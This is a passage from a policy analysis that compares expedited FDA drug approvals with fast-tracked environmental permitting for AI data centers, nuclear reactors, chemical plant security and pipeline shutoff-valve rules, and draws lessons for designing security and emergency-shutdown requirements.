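Studies of the faster routes mostly address a different problem from deadlines. *Safety related label changes for new drugs after approval in the US* (Mostaghim et al., 2017) covers 382 new drugs, 135 of which used at least one expedited program. The study matched 96 of these with drugs that had gone through the ordinary process. The expedited drugs averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, against 0.68 for the others, or roughly nine changes in a decade instead of seven. For the most serious parts of the label, the boxed warnings and the list of patients who should not take the drug, the rate was 48 percent higher. Doshi (2017), in *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*, points out that the uncertainty range for that figure is 7 to 106 percent.

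The selection effect is serious here. The FDA officials behind the Schick study argued that doctors can accept more inherent risk in a priority drug because it treats a more serious disease, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. Patients may also gain more from priority drugs, so a faster route can be worthwhile even if it produces more warnings. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites an estimate that the median priority drug adds 0.175 years of healthy life per patient, about nine weeks, while the median standard drug adds less than three days.

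Limited evidence at approval may explain more of the difference than fast review does. An analysis covered in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* linked only accelerated approval, among expedited programs, to more safety changes after a drug went on sale. Accelerated approval also has Downing's highest ratio in the table, 2.20. A 2026 study of cancer drugs, *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, found that the safety data available at approval tend to understate how harmful a drug is compared with the alternative treatment. A longer review would not fix that, because the missing information comes only from treating patients for longer.

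Some widely quoted figures cannot support either side. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval later had some FDA safety action. That count includes routine new precautions and has no comparison group of cancer drugs approved the ordinary way.

Breakthrough status is the most encouraging case for speeding up approval without losing safety. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, draws on a study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* that found the program shortened clinical development with no sign of worse safety afterward. The program gives companies early advice about what the FDA will want to see. FAST-41 similarly starts agencies talking early, but it also adds published dates.

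### A review in one or two months

The FDA's most extreme attempt to speed up reviews was the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot that Commissioner Marty Makary launched in 2025. A company whose drug served one of five national priorities could get a review in one to two months, with frequent contact with staff and a decision by a council of senior reviewers from different fields. Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA office that reviews new drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to RAPS. Experts also questioned how the agency chose the winners (Barrie, 2026, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*).

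The program seems to have stalled. McGovern reported in November 2026 that the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers, none since Makary left in May (*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*), but the health department said the pilot was continuing.

Nobody knows yet whether the vouchers made drugs less safe, and it may take years to find out. In Downing's study, the typical first safety event came 4.2 years after approval. Even if the FDA approved a drug for all 22 vouchers, the group would have about one safety event a year at that study's average rate. If the shorter review doubled the rate to about two a year, it would take several years to distinguish the increase from chance.

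### How far the comparison with permits goes

The drug results don't transfer directly to permits. An FDA reviewer who still has doubts at the deadline can say no, and the agency approves about 60 percent of the 100 to 150 new drug applications it receives each year, according to Cohen and colleagues. A biologist writing an environmental assessment has no such power. FDA reviewers also know which question they must answer, however rushed they are, because a company has to show that its drug is safe and effective. Under NEPA, a rushed team may drop a question altogether, as the Bureau of Land Management nearly did with the groundwater at the Velvet-Wood mine.

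The FDA can also correct mistakes after it approves a drug. Of 110 new drugs and biologics that it approved from 2009 through 2012, 97 carried at least one requirement for further study after approval, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. When doctors report a new danger, the agency can change the label or take the drug off the market. An agency that approves a badly routed transmission line can do little about it later.

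A rushed environmental review should change fewer outcomes than a rushed drug review, because NEPA does not control the decision. But when a rushed environmental review does lead to a mistake, the mistake is likely to last longer, and fewer people will be looking for it. The 1.90 multiplier from the drug studies therefore can't be applied to the accident rate of power lines.

The deadlines for drug and NEPA reviews also differ in funding. The 1992 law imposed deadlines and paid for more reviewers, and staffing at the FDA's drug center more than doubled between 1981 and 2005. In 2023, Congress set deadlines for NEPA reviews without similar fees tied to meeting them. If deadline pressure caused problems at an agency that was growing, it could well cause more at an agency without that growth.

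Permitting agencies and drug regulators face much the same incentives, however, because a late decision is easier to see than a weak analysis. The finding most likely to carry over is therefore the pile-up of decisions just before a deadline. Researchers could look for one now by using the Council on Environmental Quality's dates to count how many months agencies took to finish each impact statement they began after the two-year deadline became law. A spike in months 23 and 24 would mean that the deadline was forcing agencies to finish. Auditors could then compare a sample of those statements with ones finished in month 15, which would be far more useful than comparing fast reviews with slow ones.

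A security review for AI data centers could resemble drug review more closely than NEPA review does, if Congress gave an agency a standard to apply and the power to refuse. The drug evidence would then be a better guide, and it suggests watching the end of the process, when agencies tend to settle the wording of permit conditions, as they do with drug labels. An agency facing a deadline might correctly approve a data center but leave its emergency-shutdown condition vague about who can order a shutdown or how often the operator must practice one.

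Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs approved in the December rush, which regulators would re-examine in early January before the drugs went on sale. The same idea would suit a data center that takes a year or more to build. The permitting agency could meet its deadline for approving construction, then review the security and shutdown conditions again before the operator turned on the servers. In the first review, though, it would have to settle any condition that depends on the wiring or the cooling system.

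## What has happened at AI data centers approved under shorter review

There is much less evidence on AI data centers than there is on the FDA, and it consists of permit files, several lawsuits and news reporting. Nobody has drawn a random sample of approvals, as GAO did for oil and gas wells. Journalists and environmental groups picked most of the known cases because something already seemed wrong, so the cases, like the accident inquiries, can show how a shortcut works but not how often it goes badly. The cases also concern air, water and radiation, and none involves stolen model weights or a failed emergency shutdown.

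Few AI data centers approved under shorter review go through the NEPA reviews that Executive Order 14318 and the December 2026 law shorten, because most large data centers are on private land. Developers have saved time mainly on state air permits and federal wetlands permits.

### How Texas approved power plants as small sources

*This permit, common for dry cleaners* (Simon, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, found that Texas had let dozens of data centers build large power sources with little or no public notice. The data centers used minor air permits, the kind that dry cleaners and auto body shops usually get. One of these data centers is OpenAI's flagship Stargate campus in Abilene, which covers 1,100 acres and has its own 360-megawatt gas plant. Stargate is the $500 billion venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025 to build AI data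 centers.

The Clean Air Act sorts new sources of pollution by how much they could emit in a year. The threshold for a major source is as high as 250 tons of one pollutant where the air meets federal standards, and much lower where it doesn't. A developer whose project would be above the threshold needs a major permit, which involves a review of pollution controls, modeling of the local air, and public comment.

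Suppose a company's turbines could emit 400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The company can accept an enforceable limit of 240 tons and meet it by running the turbines less or cleaning the exhaust. The plant then counts as a "synthetic minor" source, a term EPA explains in *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026).

A minor source may qualify for a permit by rule, a standard approval that regulators write in advance for a category of similar equipment. The company shows that its equipment fits the category, and staff confirm it. The public can comment when regulators create the category, but may have no chance to when a company uses it. According to Simon, data center developers got their minor permits first and so avoided the major review.

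Texas's standby engine category covers generators that run no more than 10 percent of the hours of the equipment they back up, or up to 876 hours a year for a data center that never closes. TechRadar's *AI data centers in Texas are using a permit* reported that the state's AI sites had more than 2,100 diesel generators under minor permits. If each produced two megawatts, a common size, together they could match the output of about four large nuclear reactors.

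This is the reasoning behind a categorical exclusion, applied under a different law, and it has the same weakness. Regulators judged that one small engine does little harm, but no one has to assess the combined effect of 60 engines on one site. Similarly, the Pinedale field office could approve wells one at a time without studying the whole gas field.

Some permits set emission limits just below the threshold for a major source. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes a Texas permit that limits the developer VoltaGrid to 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, in an area where the threshold is 50 tons. The difference is 60 pounds, or about five hours of emissions for a plant that emitted at its limit evenly through the year.

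In July 2026 three advocacy groups, the Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen, gave notice that they intended to sue VoltaGrid and the data center company Vantage. They allege that companies divide or limit projects to qualify for minor permits. Accepting a limit is lawful and can make a plant cleaner, because the operator has to buy better controls or burn less gas, but dividing one plant into two on paper does not reduce its emissions. The 49.97-ton figure is consistent with either limiting a plant or dividing it.

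The permits and Floodlight's thermal images of a running turbine at Abilene are solid evidence that the shortcut exists and that a large plant used it. Whether Texas intended the shortcut is a matter of opinion. Kathryn Guerra, who worked for the state's environmental regulator before joining Public Citizen, told Simon that the lack of notice "feels pretty intentional." Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, answered that the campus has helped the local economy and that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and roads, which may be true but doesn't address the air permit.

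Omaira Garcia, whose house is about 500 yards from the plant, learned about the project only after construction began in 2024. She lost the chance to comment, though nobody knows whether commenting would have changed anything. A major review might have required better exhaust controls, or it might have approved the same turbines a year later. By a rough calculation, a 360-megawatt gas plant running nonstop releases about 1.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year under either permit.

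In the fall of 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, who had called the industry the state's "gold rush," ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the state's grid. He also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for them until the audit was complete. An audit of grid connections was poorly suited to the dispute, since many of the disputed power plants sit beside the data centers and supply them directly.

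The regulator also had trouble stopping approvals. Foxhall (2026), in *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*, reported that officials disabled an online filing system in October after watchdog groups objected that data center permits were still being issued. Days later, Larned (2026), in *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals*, found that the regulator had suspended construction stormwater approvals for data centers, while certifications of air emissions appeared to continue. If officials had to turn off a website to stop approvals, many of those approvals were probably issued without anyone making a decision, which would leave no one to add a security condition suited to a particular facility.

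Texas's pause on environmental permits for data centers ended on November 16. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported this the next day, and Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) complained that the regulator had resumed permitting without telling the public.

### Wetlands that no longer count

Developers once considered the Clean Water Act permit for filling streams and wetlands, which the Army Corps of Engineers issues, one of the slowest they needed. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Act protects a wetland only if it has a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent stream, river or lake. Many wetlands that fill only after rain, or that are separated from the nearest river by a strip of dry land, lost federal protection.

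If every wetland on a developer's site now falls outside the Act, the developer needs no federal wetlands permit and may not have to contact the Corps at all. If a few wetlands still count, the developer has fewer acres to report, often few enough to qualify for a general permit. The Corps writes general permits in advance for categories of work that do limited damage, typically filling no more than half an acre, and checks each project against the terms without asking for public comment.

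In *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, Willson (2026) analyzed 95 Army Corps of Engineers documents and permit records from January 2024 through June 2026 and found at least 26 data centers being built in streams and wetlands under streamlined permits. Dozens more, in states such as Texas, Utah and West Virginia, had no wetlands permit.

One of the 26 is an Amazon-backed project near Canton, Ohio. The Corps issued the only federal permit it needed in August 2025, without giving the public a chance to comment. Krista Meredith, who lives nearby, learned of the project the following winter, when construction equipment was already on the site. Amazon told Willson that it identifies natural resources early and tries not to disturb them.

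The developers of another Stargate site, covering more than 600 acres in Milam County, Texas, had applied for a permit. After the EPA told its field staff in 2025 to read *Sackett* even more narrowly, the developers concluded that federal law no longer covered the site's wetlands and withdrew the application. A project spokesperson confirmed that the project needed no permit.

Nobody in these cases skipped a required check, because the Court removed the requirement. That also ended any NEPA review of the permit and left opponents with less to challenge in court. The federal government can't pursue a company for damage to wetlands that the Act no longer covers, and only some states have their own wetland laws.

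Removing a review requirement also removes most of the records. Willson could count the streamlined permits because the Corps recorded them, but developers who never applied to the Corps left almost no records. As a result, nobody knows how many acres data centers have filled, or whether a review would have saved any. A security rule that exempted facilities below some size would leave the same gap in the records unless exempt operators still had to register.

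### Turbines on trailers in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and that is now part of SpaceX, took a more aggressive position than the Texas developers. It argued that its turbines needed no construction permit at all, because they were temporary.

The dispute began in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI opened its Colossus data center in 2024. The local utility could not quickly supply enough electricity, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Aerial photographs that the Southern Environmental Law Center published in April 2025 showed 35 of them. County health officials had accepted that their permit rules did not cover turbines that stayed less than a year. In July 2025, after months of protest, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

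By then, xAI was planning a second data center, Colossus 2, and it put the turbines for that one across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also let them run as temporary equipment. The NAACP sued under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce the law. According to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*, the suit accuses the company of unlawfully installing and running dozens of turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* put the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. The nitrogen oxides figure is 100 times VoltaGrid's limit, and even a tenth of it would put the plant far above the major-source threshold.

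The Justice Department sided with xAI and argued that it had the power to end the NAACP's suit. In October 2026, Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi let the government join the case but rejected that argument, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

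On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the ruling that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air plan. Brown held that the NAACP had standing to sue under the Act and that citizen suits are constitutional. The court has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the ruling removes one of the company's main arguments, since turbines that are not mobile sources are hard to exempt from the ordinary permit rules.

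In this case, state and county officials accepted the company's description of its equipment and left private plaintiffs to test it in court. Earthjustice, which opposes the government's position, calls such suits a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act, in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Air law allows these suits, but a security requirement for AI data centers would not unless Congress provided for them, and even then residents would rarely have the information to sue.

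xAI also told a federal appeals court, while seeking to pause the suit, that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting. That argument could be used against almost any duty that might interrupt a frontier compute facility, including an order to shut it down until the operator fixes its security. The companies whose models matter most to the military would be the hardest to stop.

### Sixty-two generators in Vineland

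The DataOne campus in Vineland, New Jersey, is a $17 billion project with a planned demand of 350 megawatts. It will supply Microsoft with computing power through the Dutch company Nebius. DataOne first applied for an air permit for more than 30 large gas engines. State officials found several deficiencies in the application, and the company withdrew it in May 2026, saying it would instead use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and pollute the local air much less.

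Until the fuel cells were ready, the site ran on gas generators the size of tractor-trailers. Simon (2026), in *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*, reported in August that thermal drone images showed at least 45 of 62 generators running. The state confirmed that it had issued no permits for generators there and had no applications under review. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, said the company was breaking federal law and should stop immediately.

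State inspectors had seen all 62 generators on July 29, about three weeks before the drone flight that put them in the news, and had not finished deciding whether the site complied. A company that sells satellite and thermal data had apparently recorded 25 running in late June.

The start date is less clear. Inspectors said the generators were not there in December 2025, but maintenance logs that Simon cites suggest the first ones started in October. Either the inspectors missed a few machines, or the logs cover units running somewhere else.

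On September 22, New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million, the state's largest penalty against a data center. The fine was about $17,000 per generator, or 0.006 percent of the project's value. The state gave the company 45 days to get permits or shut the generators down, and let them keep running in the meantime. *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026) quotes a local advocate who wanted them shut off immediately. DataOne said it disagreed with the state's finding but would apply for the permits. It also said it had its approvals for the fuel cells. The company could also appeal the fine (Hayes, 2026, *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*).

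Vineland is a poor example of fast review because the state reviewed the engines fairly strictly and caught problems. The company then operated without a permit, and the penalty was tiny compared with the cost of leaving a data center idle. Strict review can lead operators to bypass it when power is scarce and fines are small. A security requirement would therefore need either penalties large enough to deter this or a permit the operator physically needs, such as permission to connect to the grid.

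Gas generators are unusually easy to detect because they are hot, loud and visible from the air, but it still took at least a month to get from the first thermal images to a state inspection. A drone flight over a data center would not reveal that too many employees can copy a model.

### What the EPA changed in 2026

While these disputes went on, the EPA was loosening several of the rules behind them. Only some of the changes are in force.

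| Change | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Acid rain guidance | Exempts power plants with no connection to the public grid | Issued July 16, 2026 |
| Notice of minor air permits | Lets states decide whether to tell the public or take comments | Proposed in July; not final as of October 6 |
| Start of construction | Lets developers build more before they have an air permit | Proposed in May |
| Portable turbines | Could treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment | Under consideration, according to an advocate |

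The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, has greatly reduced sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. The EPA (2026) reasons that the program applies to plants that sell electricity or must report to the Energy Department as generating units, and that a plant serving only its own data center does neither. The agency adds that the program may apply to such a plant if it later connects to the grid.

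The effect on emissions is probably modest, because natural gas contains little sulfur and the program's nitrogen oxide limits cover only coal boilers. The loss of data may matter more, because plants in the program have to measure their exhaust continuously and report hourly figures that anyone can look up. Outsiders would most want those figures for a plant like VoltaGrid's, which is 60 pounds below a legal threshold. Another permit may still require monitoring, but it may not be as detailed or as public.

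The proposal on public notice goes further. Under current federal rules, a state must publish its analysis of a new source, major or minor, advertise it locally and take comments for 30 days. The EPA would drop that requirement for minor sources. In its announcement (2026), the agency notes that the Clean Air Act doesn't require comment periods for minor sources, that these sources generally have limited effects, and that emission standards would stay the same. States could keep their comment periods.

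The legal argument is reasonable, but the claim about limited effects, which holds for a dry cleaner, is much weaker for a plant that could power a city and counts as minor because it accepted an emissions limit. Mike Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality office, said in *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (Daly, 2026) that residents of one state could be "kept completely in the dark" while a neighboring state kept its oversight. The change would matter least where permits by rule already give no notice of individual projects, as in parts of the Texas system, and most in states that take public comments only because federal rules require it.

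The EPA had received more than 4,200 comments on its proposal when the comment period closed on August 21 (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*). Nearly 200 groups asked the agency to withdraw the proposal (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Coalition Urges EPA to Keep Public Participation Requirements for Air Permits*).

The construction proposal could repeat the problem at Ivanpah, where the tortoise limit came too late to move the plant. An emergency-shutdown requirement depends on switches and wiring, so letting construction start before the permit is issued could be worse for it than shortening the review.

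John Walke, who directs federal clean air work at the Natural Resources Defense Council, told Harder that the EPA was rushing out a rule on portable turbines. The agency didn't confirm this and pointed to a January 2026 rule with an exclusion that takes effect only if the EPA adopts separate standards for portable turbines. Those standards would give companies in xAI's position an argument that Judge Brown rejected under the current Mississippi plan.

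The agency says these changes speed up permitting without weakening protection. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, disagrees in *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers*. It counts at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that could increase health risks from pollution or weaken protections, 17 of which mention AI or data centers. It acknowledges that no study has calculated their combined effect on health.

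The network cites a 2026 estimate that data center pollution could cause $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion a year in health damage by 2028. More than 90 percent of that comes from the power plants that supply the electricity, and the rest comes from all other sources, including generators on site. On those figures, even a perfect review of every turbine at every data center would prevent less than 10 percent of the damage. The estimate also assumes the older rules, so it can't be used to tell whether the 2026 changes made things worse.

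### Reactors on a deadline

Technology companies also want nuclear power for their data centers, and the government has acted to shorten reactor reviews. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses civilian reactors, to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. The order also called for caps on the hourly fees that the Commission charges applicants, so a late review would cost the agency money.

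The FDA has a similar arrangement, except that drug companies' fees paid for more reviewers, while a cap on fees would leave the Commission with less money to finish the hardest cases. The drug studies suggest that licenses issued in month 17 or 18 deserve a close look. In December 2025 the Commission's staff completed the safety evaluation for TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and ahead of its own schedule.

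A separate order the same day created a pilot program at the Energy Department, which can authorize test reactors without a license from the Commission. The order set a goal for at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025, including one from Aalo, which designs small reactors for data centers. A company still needs the Commission's license to sell power commercially, but Executive Order 14300 told the Commission to set up a quicker path for designs that the Energy Department has already tested. A weak check in the pilot program could therefore carry over into the later license.

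Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry. Congress broke it up to separate those roles, partly because critics thought it was too lenient with the industry. The Energy Department has long overseen its own reactors safely enough, but it had not done this for a group of private companies racing to meet a deadline the president had set.

In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety orders for the program and shared them with the companies but not the public. The new versions were more than 750 pages shorter. They loosened protections for groundwater, dropped the rule that operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and raised the dose that triggers an accident investigation. The department said it was cutting unnecessary regulation without jeopardizing safety. Edwin Lyman of the Union of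 Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, said the department was wrecking the system that had prevented another Three Mile Island.

Page counts are as poor a measure here as they are for impact statements, and some of the old orders were probably redundant. The changes in substance are harder to dismiss because they alter the standard a reactor has to meet, as well as the time spent checking it. A faster review alone would have left the dose rule in place. The reactors are too new for anyone to know whether these changes will cause harm.

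The department also cut security rules. According to NPR, it replaced seven directives totaling more than 500 pages with one 23-page order, and dropped detailed requirements for guards' firearms training, emergency drills and working hours. Those rules protect nuclear material, not AI models, but they are the closest in these cases to the security requirements people now want at data centers.

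## What happened to safety and security conditions after approval

A reactor's operator has to follow security rules for as long as the reactor runs, and officials can loosen those rules at any time, as the Energy Department did. A security or shutdown requirement for an AI data center would work the same way. Even a well-written permit condition could fail ten years later because no inspector had visited since the building opened.

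For decades, agencies have imposed lasting duties, most of them environmental promises. Three smaller programs come closer to what people want for data centers: security rules for chemical plants, shutoff valves on gas pipelines, and a Texas law for cutting off large power users in a grid emergency.

### Promises to reduce environmental harm

Many findings of no significant impact depend on promises of mitigation, like the one to move three towers away from a nesting site. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) points out that developers don't always keep these promises. When they do, the agency may not monitor the results, or may not publish them.

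The Council on Environmental Quality tried to fix this with a memo to every federal department, *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011). It advised agencies to rely only on mitigation they had the authority and money to secure, and to write it into permits as a binding condition. It also advised them to monitor whether the developer did the work and whether the work reduced the harm.

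The Council's 2011 memo was only advice. The Supreme Court had held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA requires an agency to discuss mitigation but not to adopt a plan for carrying it out. In 2024 the Council issued a rule requiring agencies to publish a monitoring and compliance plan when a decision relied on mitigation. It began rescinding its NEPA rules the next year and has also withdrawn the memo. As agencies rewrite their procedures under the new Act, each can largely decide whether to keep monitoring.

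The best evidence on whether agencies checked comes from two GAO audits in 2005. One looked at the Army Corps of Engineers, which often requires companies that fill wetlands to restore or create others. GAO read 152 files in which the company had to do this work itself. The Corps had asked for monitoring reports in 89 of them, but only 21 of those files contained evidence that it had received one. Only 15 percent of the 152 files showed that the Corps had inspected the work. These were binding permit conditions, and in most cases the Corps did not know whether the company was meeting them. At the same inspection rate, inspectors would visit six of 40 frontier compute facilities.

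The Corps did better with mitigation banks, businesses that restore wetlands and sell credits to developers. Of the 60 banks that had to report, 70 percent had at least one report on file. A bank is large, does one thing, and needs the Corps to approve its credits. Frontier compute facilities are also few and large, so an agency might track them better than the Corps tracked hundreds of small wetlands, particularly if operators kept needing something from the agency.

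The other audit connects faster permitting to weaker follow-up. Drilling permits at the Bureau of Land Management more than tripled between 1999 and 2004. Officials in five of the eight field offices GAO visited said processing permits left staff less time for work such as environmental inspections. This happened without a decision to inspect less, because the same staff did both jobs and only the permits had applicants waiting.

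Both audits are old. Since 2008, a federal rule has required at least five years of monitoring for most wetland restoration. Neither audit can show whether the 2011 memo helped while it was in effect.

### Security rules for chemical plants

In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at chemical plants because it feared that terrorists would steal chemicals for bombs or attack a plant near a city. Under its program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the department listed about 300 dangerous chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. Any site that held more than the threshold had to report it, whether the site was new or old.

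Analysts used the reports to pick out the high-risk sites and sort them into four tiers. Each of these sites wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, theft, computer systems and background checks. The department expected more of sites in the higher tiers. An inspector visited each site before the department approved its plan, and inspectors later returned to check whether the site was following it.

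Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan just because it lacked a particular measure, so a plant could choose guards, cameras or smaller stocks if the result was good enough. A security requirement for data centers would probably work the same way, because no regulator could specify the right equipment several years ahead. The drawback is that an inspector has to judge whether a whole plan is adequate, which takes more skill than checking that a fence is eight feet high.

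In 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the plans already in its queue, and found that the method for ranking sites left out how vulnerable each one was to attack. By 2015 the department had cut the wait to about a year. But GAO now estimated that 44 percent of the sites with a toxic release threat had misreported how far a dangerous cloud could travel. The department used that distance to help set each site's tier.

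Inspectors had also begun returning to approved sites, and 34 of the first 69 they checked were not fully following their plans, even though the companies had written the plans themselves and knew that inspectors were coming. This is useful evidence for anyone designing a security requirement, because without the return visits the department would have counted all 69 sites as secure.

In a 2018 audit, GAO reported that the department's performance measure did not capture how much less vulnerable a plant became after carrying out its plan. In 2020 GAO found that the program's cybersecurity guidance, written for about 3,300 facilities, was more than ten years old. Guidance on fences is still mostly right after that long, but a ten-year-old defense against hackers would be nearly useless at an AI company.

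Some plants never entered the system. In April 2013 a fertilizer warehouse in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The company held about 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, hundreds of times the amount that had to be reported, and had never told the Department of Homeland Security. Better security might not have prevented the explosion, whose cause remains in dispute, but the department couldn't inspect a plant it didn't know about. Frontier compute facilities would be easier for a regulator to find, because a building that draws 100 megawatts needs a utility or a power plant, but it would be harder to know which of them held valuable models.

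### How the chemical rules lapsed

CFATS never had permanent authority. Congress had extended the program four times with bipartisan support, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another two years. A motion to take up the House bill in the Senate failed on July 26, and the authority expired two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul had objected, which was enough to block the bill with the summer recess about to start.

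The chemical security standards remained in federal regulations, but nobody could enforce them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that ran the program, could no longer make plants report their chemicals, admit inspectors or carry out the security plans it had approved. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* encourages plants to keep up their security and offers voluntary help.

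Before the lapse, CISA made about 160 inspections a month, enough to reach each high-risk plant roughly every 20 months. CISA said more than a third of the visits found at least one security gap. The lapse also ended the program's requirement that plants vet prospective workers for terrorist links, which Kinnard and Santana described in an Associated Press report a month later.

Jen Easterly, CISA's director, told Bloomberg Law in *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) that each day without the program brought "greater and greater risk." She may be right, but nobody can check, because attacks on chemical plants are rare with or without inspections and we would learn very little from a few quiet years. Plants presumably kept the fences and cameras they had already paid for. Security more likely declines gradually, as guards leave, equipment ages, and inspectors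 without work find other jobs. The Congressional Research Service raised the concern about inspectors within weeks.

Two years after the lapse, Congress still had not restored the authority, and CISA's pages about the program carry a notice of the expiry with no date for a return. Leaders of chemical trade associations have been pushing to revive the program, according to 3E, a company that tracks chemical regulation, so industry opposition doesn't explain the delay. A security program can therefore end despite near-unanimous support in the House and the backing of the companies it regulates, if its authority has an expiry date and the Senate's schedule is too full to renew it in time.

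An AI security program could easily have the same weakness. Members of Congress who are unsure about a new field tend to add a sunset clause to force a second look. A safer version would keep existing duties in force until Congress votes to end them, and let only the power to add new ones expire. Writing the duty into each permit might also help, but only if some official can still inspect sites and penalize violations after the wider program expires.

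### Ninety-five minutes to close a valve

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by the utility PG&E burst under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took almost 95 minutes to stop the gas, by which time 47 million cubic feet had escaped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion*. The line had no automatic or remote-controlled valves, so workers had to close the valves by hand. Federal safety officials had been recommending automatic or remote-controlled valves for decades, according to the Associated Press' *Explosion Highlights Lax Pipeline Rules*.

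A PG&E employee's memo argued against remote valves, citing industry research that most of the damage from a rupture comes in the first 30 seconds, before any valve could help. But at San Bruno the escaping gas fed a fire that firefighters could not put out. PG&E officials later testified that a remote valve would have let them stop the gas in 20 minutes, LAist reported. Even if the research was correct about most ruptures, it may have been a poor guide to this one.

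An emergency-shutdown requirement for data centers raises the same question about timing. Cutting the power doesn't help if a thief has already copied a model's weights, but it could help a great deal if the computers are still doing something dangerous.

Besides the valves, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, blamed the state regulator for failing to notice that PG&E's program for managing pipeline safety was inadequate. It also blamed state and federal rules that exempted existing pipelines, including this one from 1956, from pressure testing. The NTSB said a test likely would have revealed the defects.

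In 2011 the NTSB recommended that the government require automatic or remote valves in populated areas. Three months later Congress told the Transportation Department's pipeline agency to write a valve rule within two years. Almost ten years after that law, Hall (2020) testified for the NTSB that the agency still had not finished the rule. The agency's proposal left some of the choice to operators, and it would not have helped at San Bruno. Congress had limited the mandate to new pipelines and to old ones that a company entirely replaced.

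The agency issued the final rule in April 2022, eleven and a half years after the explosion. It applies to larger pipelines built or replaced after that. Operators must install remote-controlled or automatic shutoff valves, or something equally effective, and close them within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture.

The standard's 30 minutes start when the operator identifies the rupture, not when the rupture occurs. According to NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report*, limitations in PG&E's monitoring system delayed staff in pinpointing the break at San Bruno. A company with similar trouble could take half an hour to identify a rupture and still close its valves on time, although the rule also requires procedures for recognizing a rupture. A data center permit that allowed ten minutes "from confirmation of an emergency" would have the same weakness, and the operator would probably be the one confirming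 it.

Companies could also use the definition of replacement to avoid installing valves. A line counts as replaced when a company puts in at least two miles of new pipe within any five-mile stretch over two years, so a company could stop at 1.9 miles. Similarly, a data center developer can set its emissions limit just under the threshold for a major permit.

The testing rules are better. Operators have to inspect each of these valves and move it at least partway once every calendar year. Where workers must travel to a valve and close it by hand, the operator has to run a yearly drill to show that they can do it within 30 minutes. If they can't, the operator has up to 12 months to fix the problem. Federal and state inspectors mostly review the operator's records of these tests. Moving a valve partway shows that it isn't stuck, but not that it will seal against escaping gas. Engineers found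 the same gap in the tests of the blowout preventer at Macondo.

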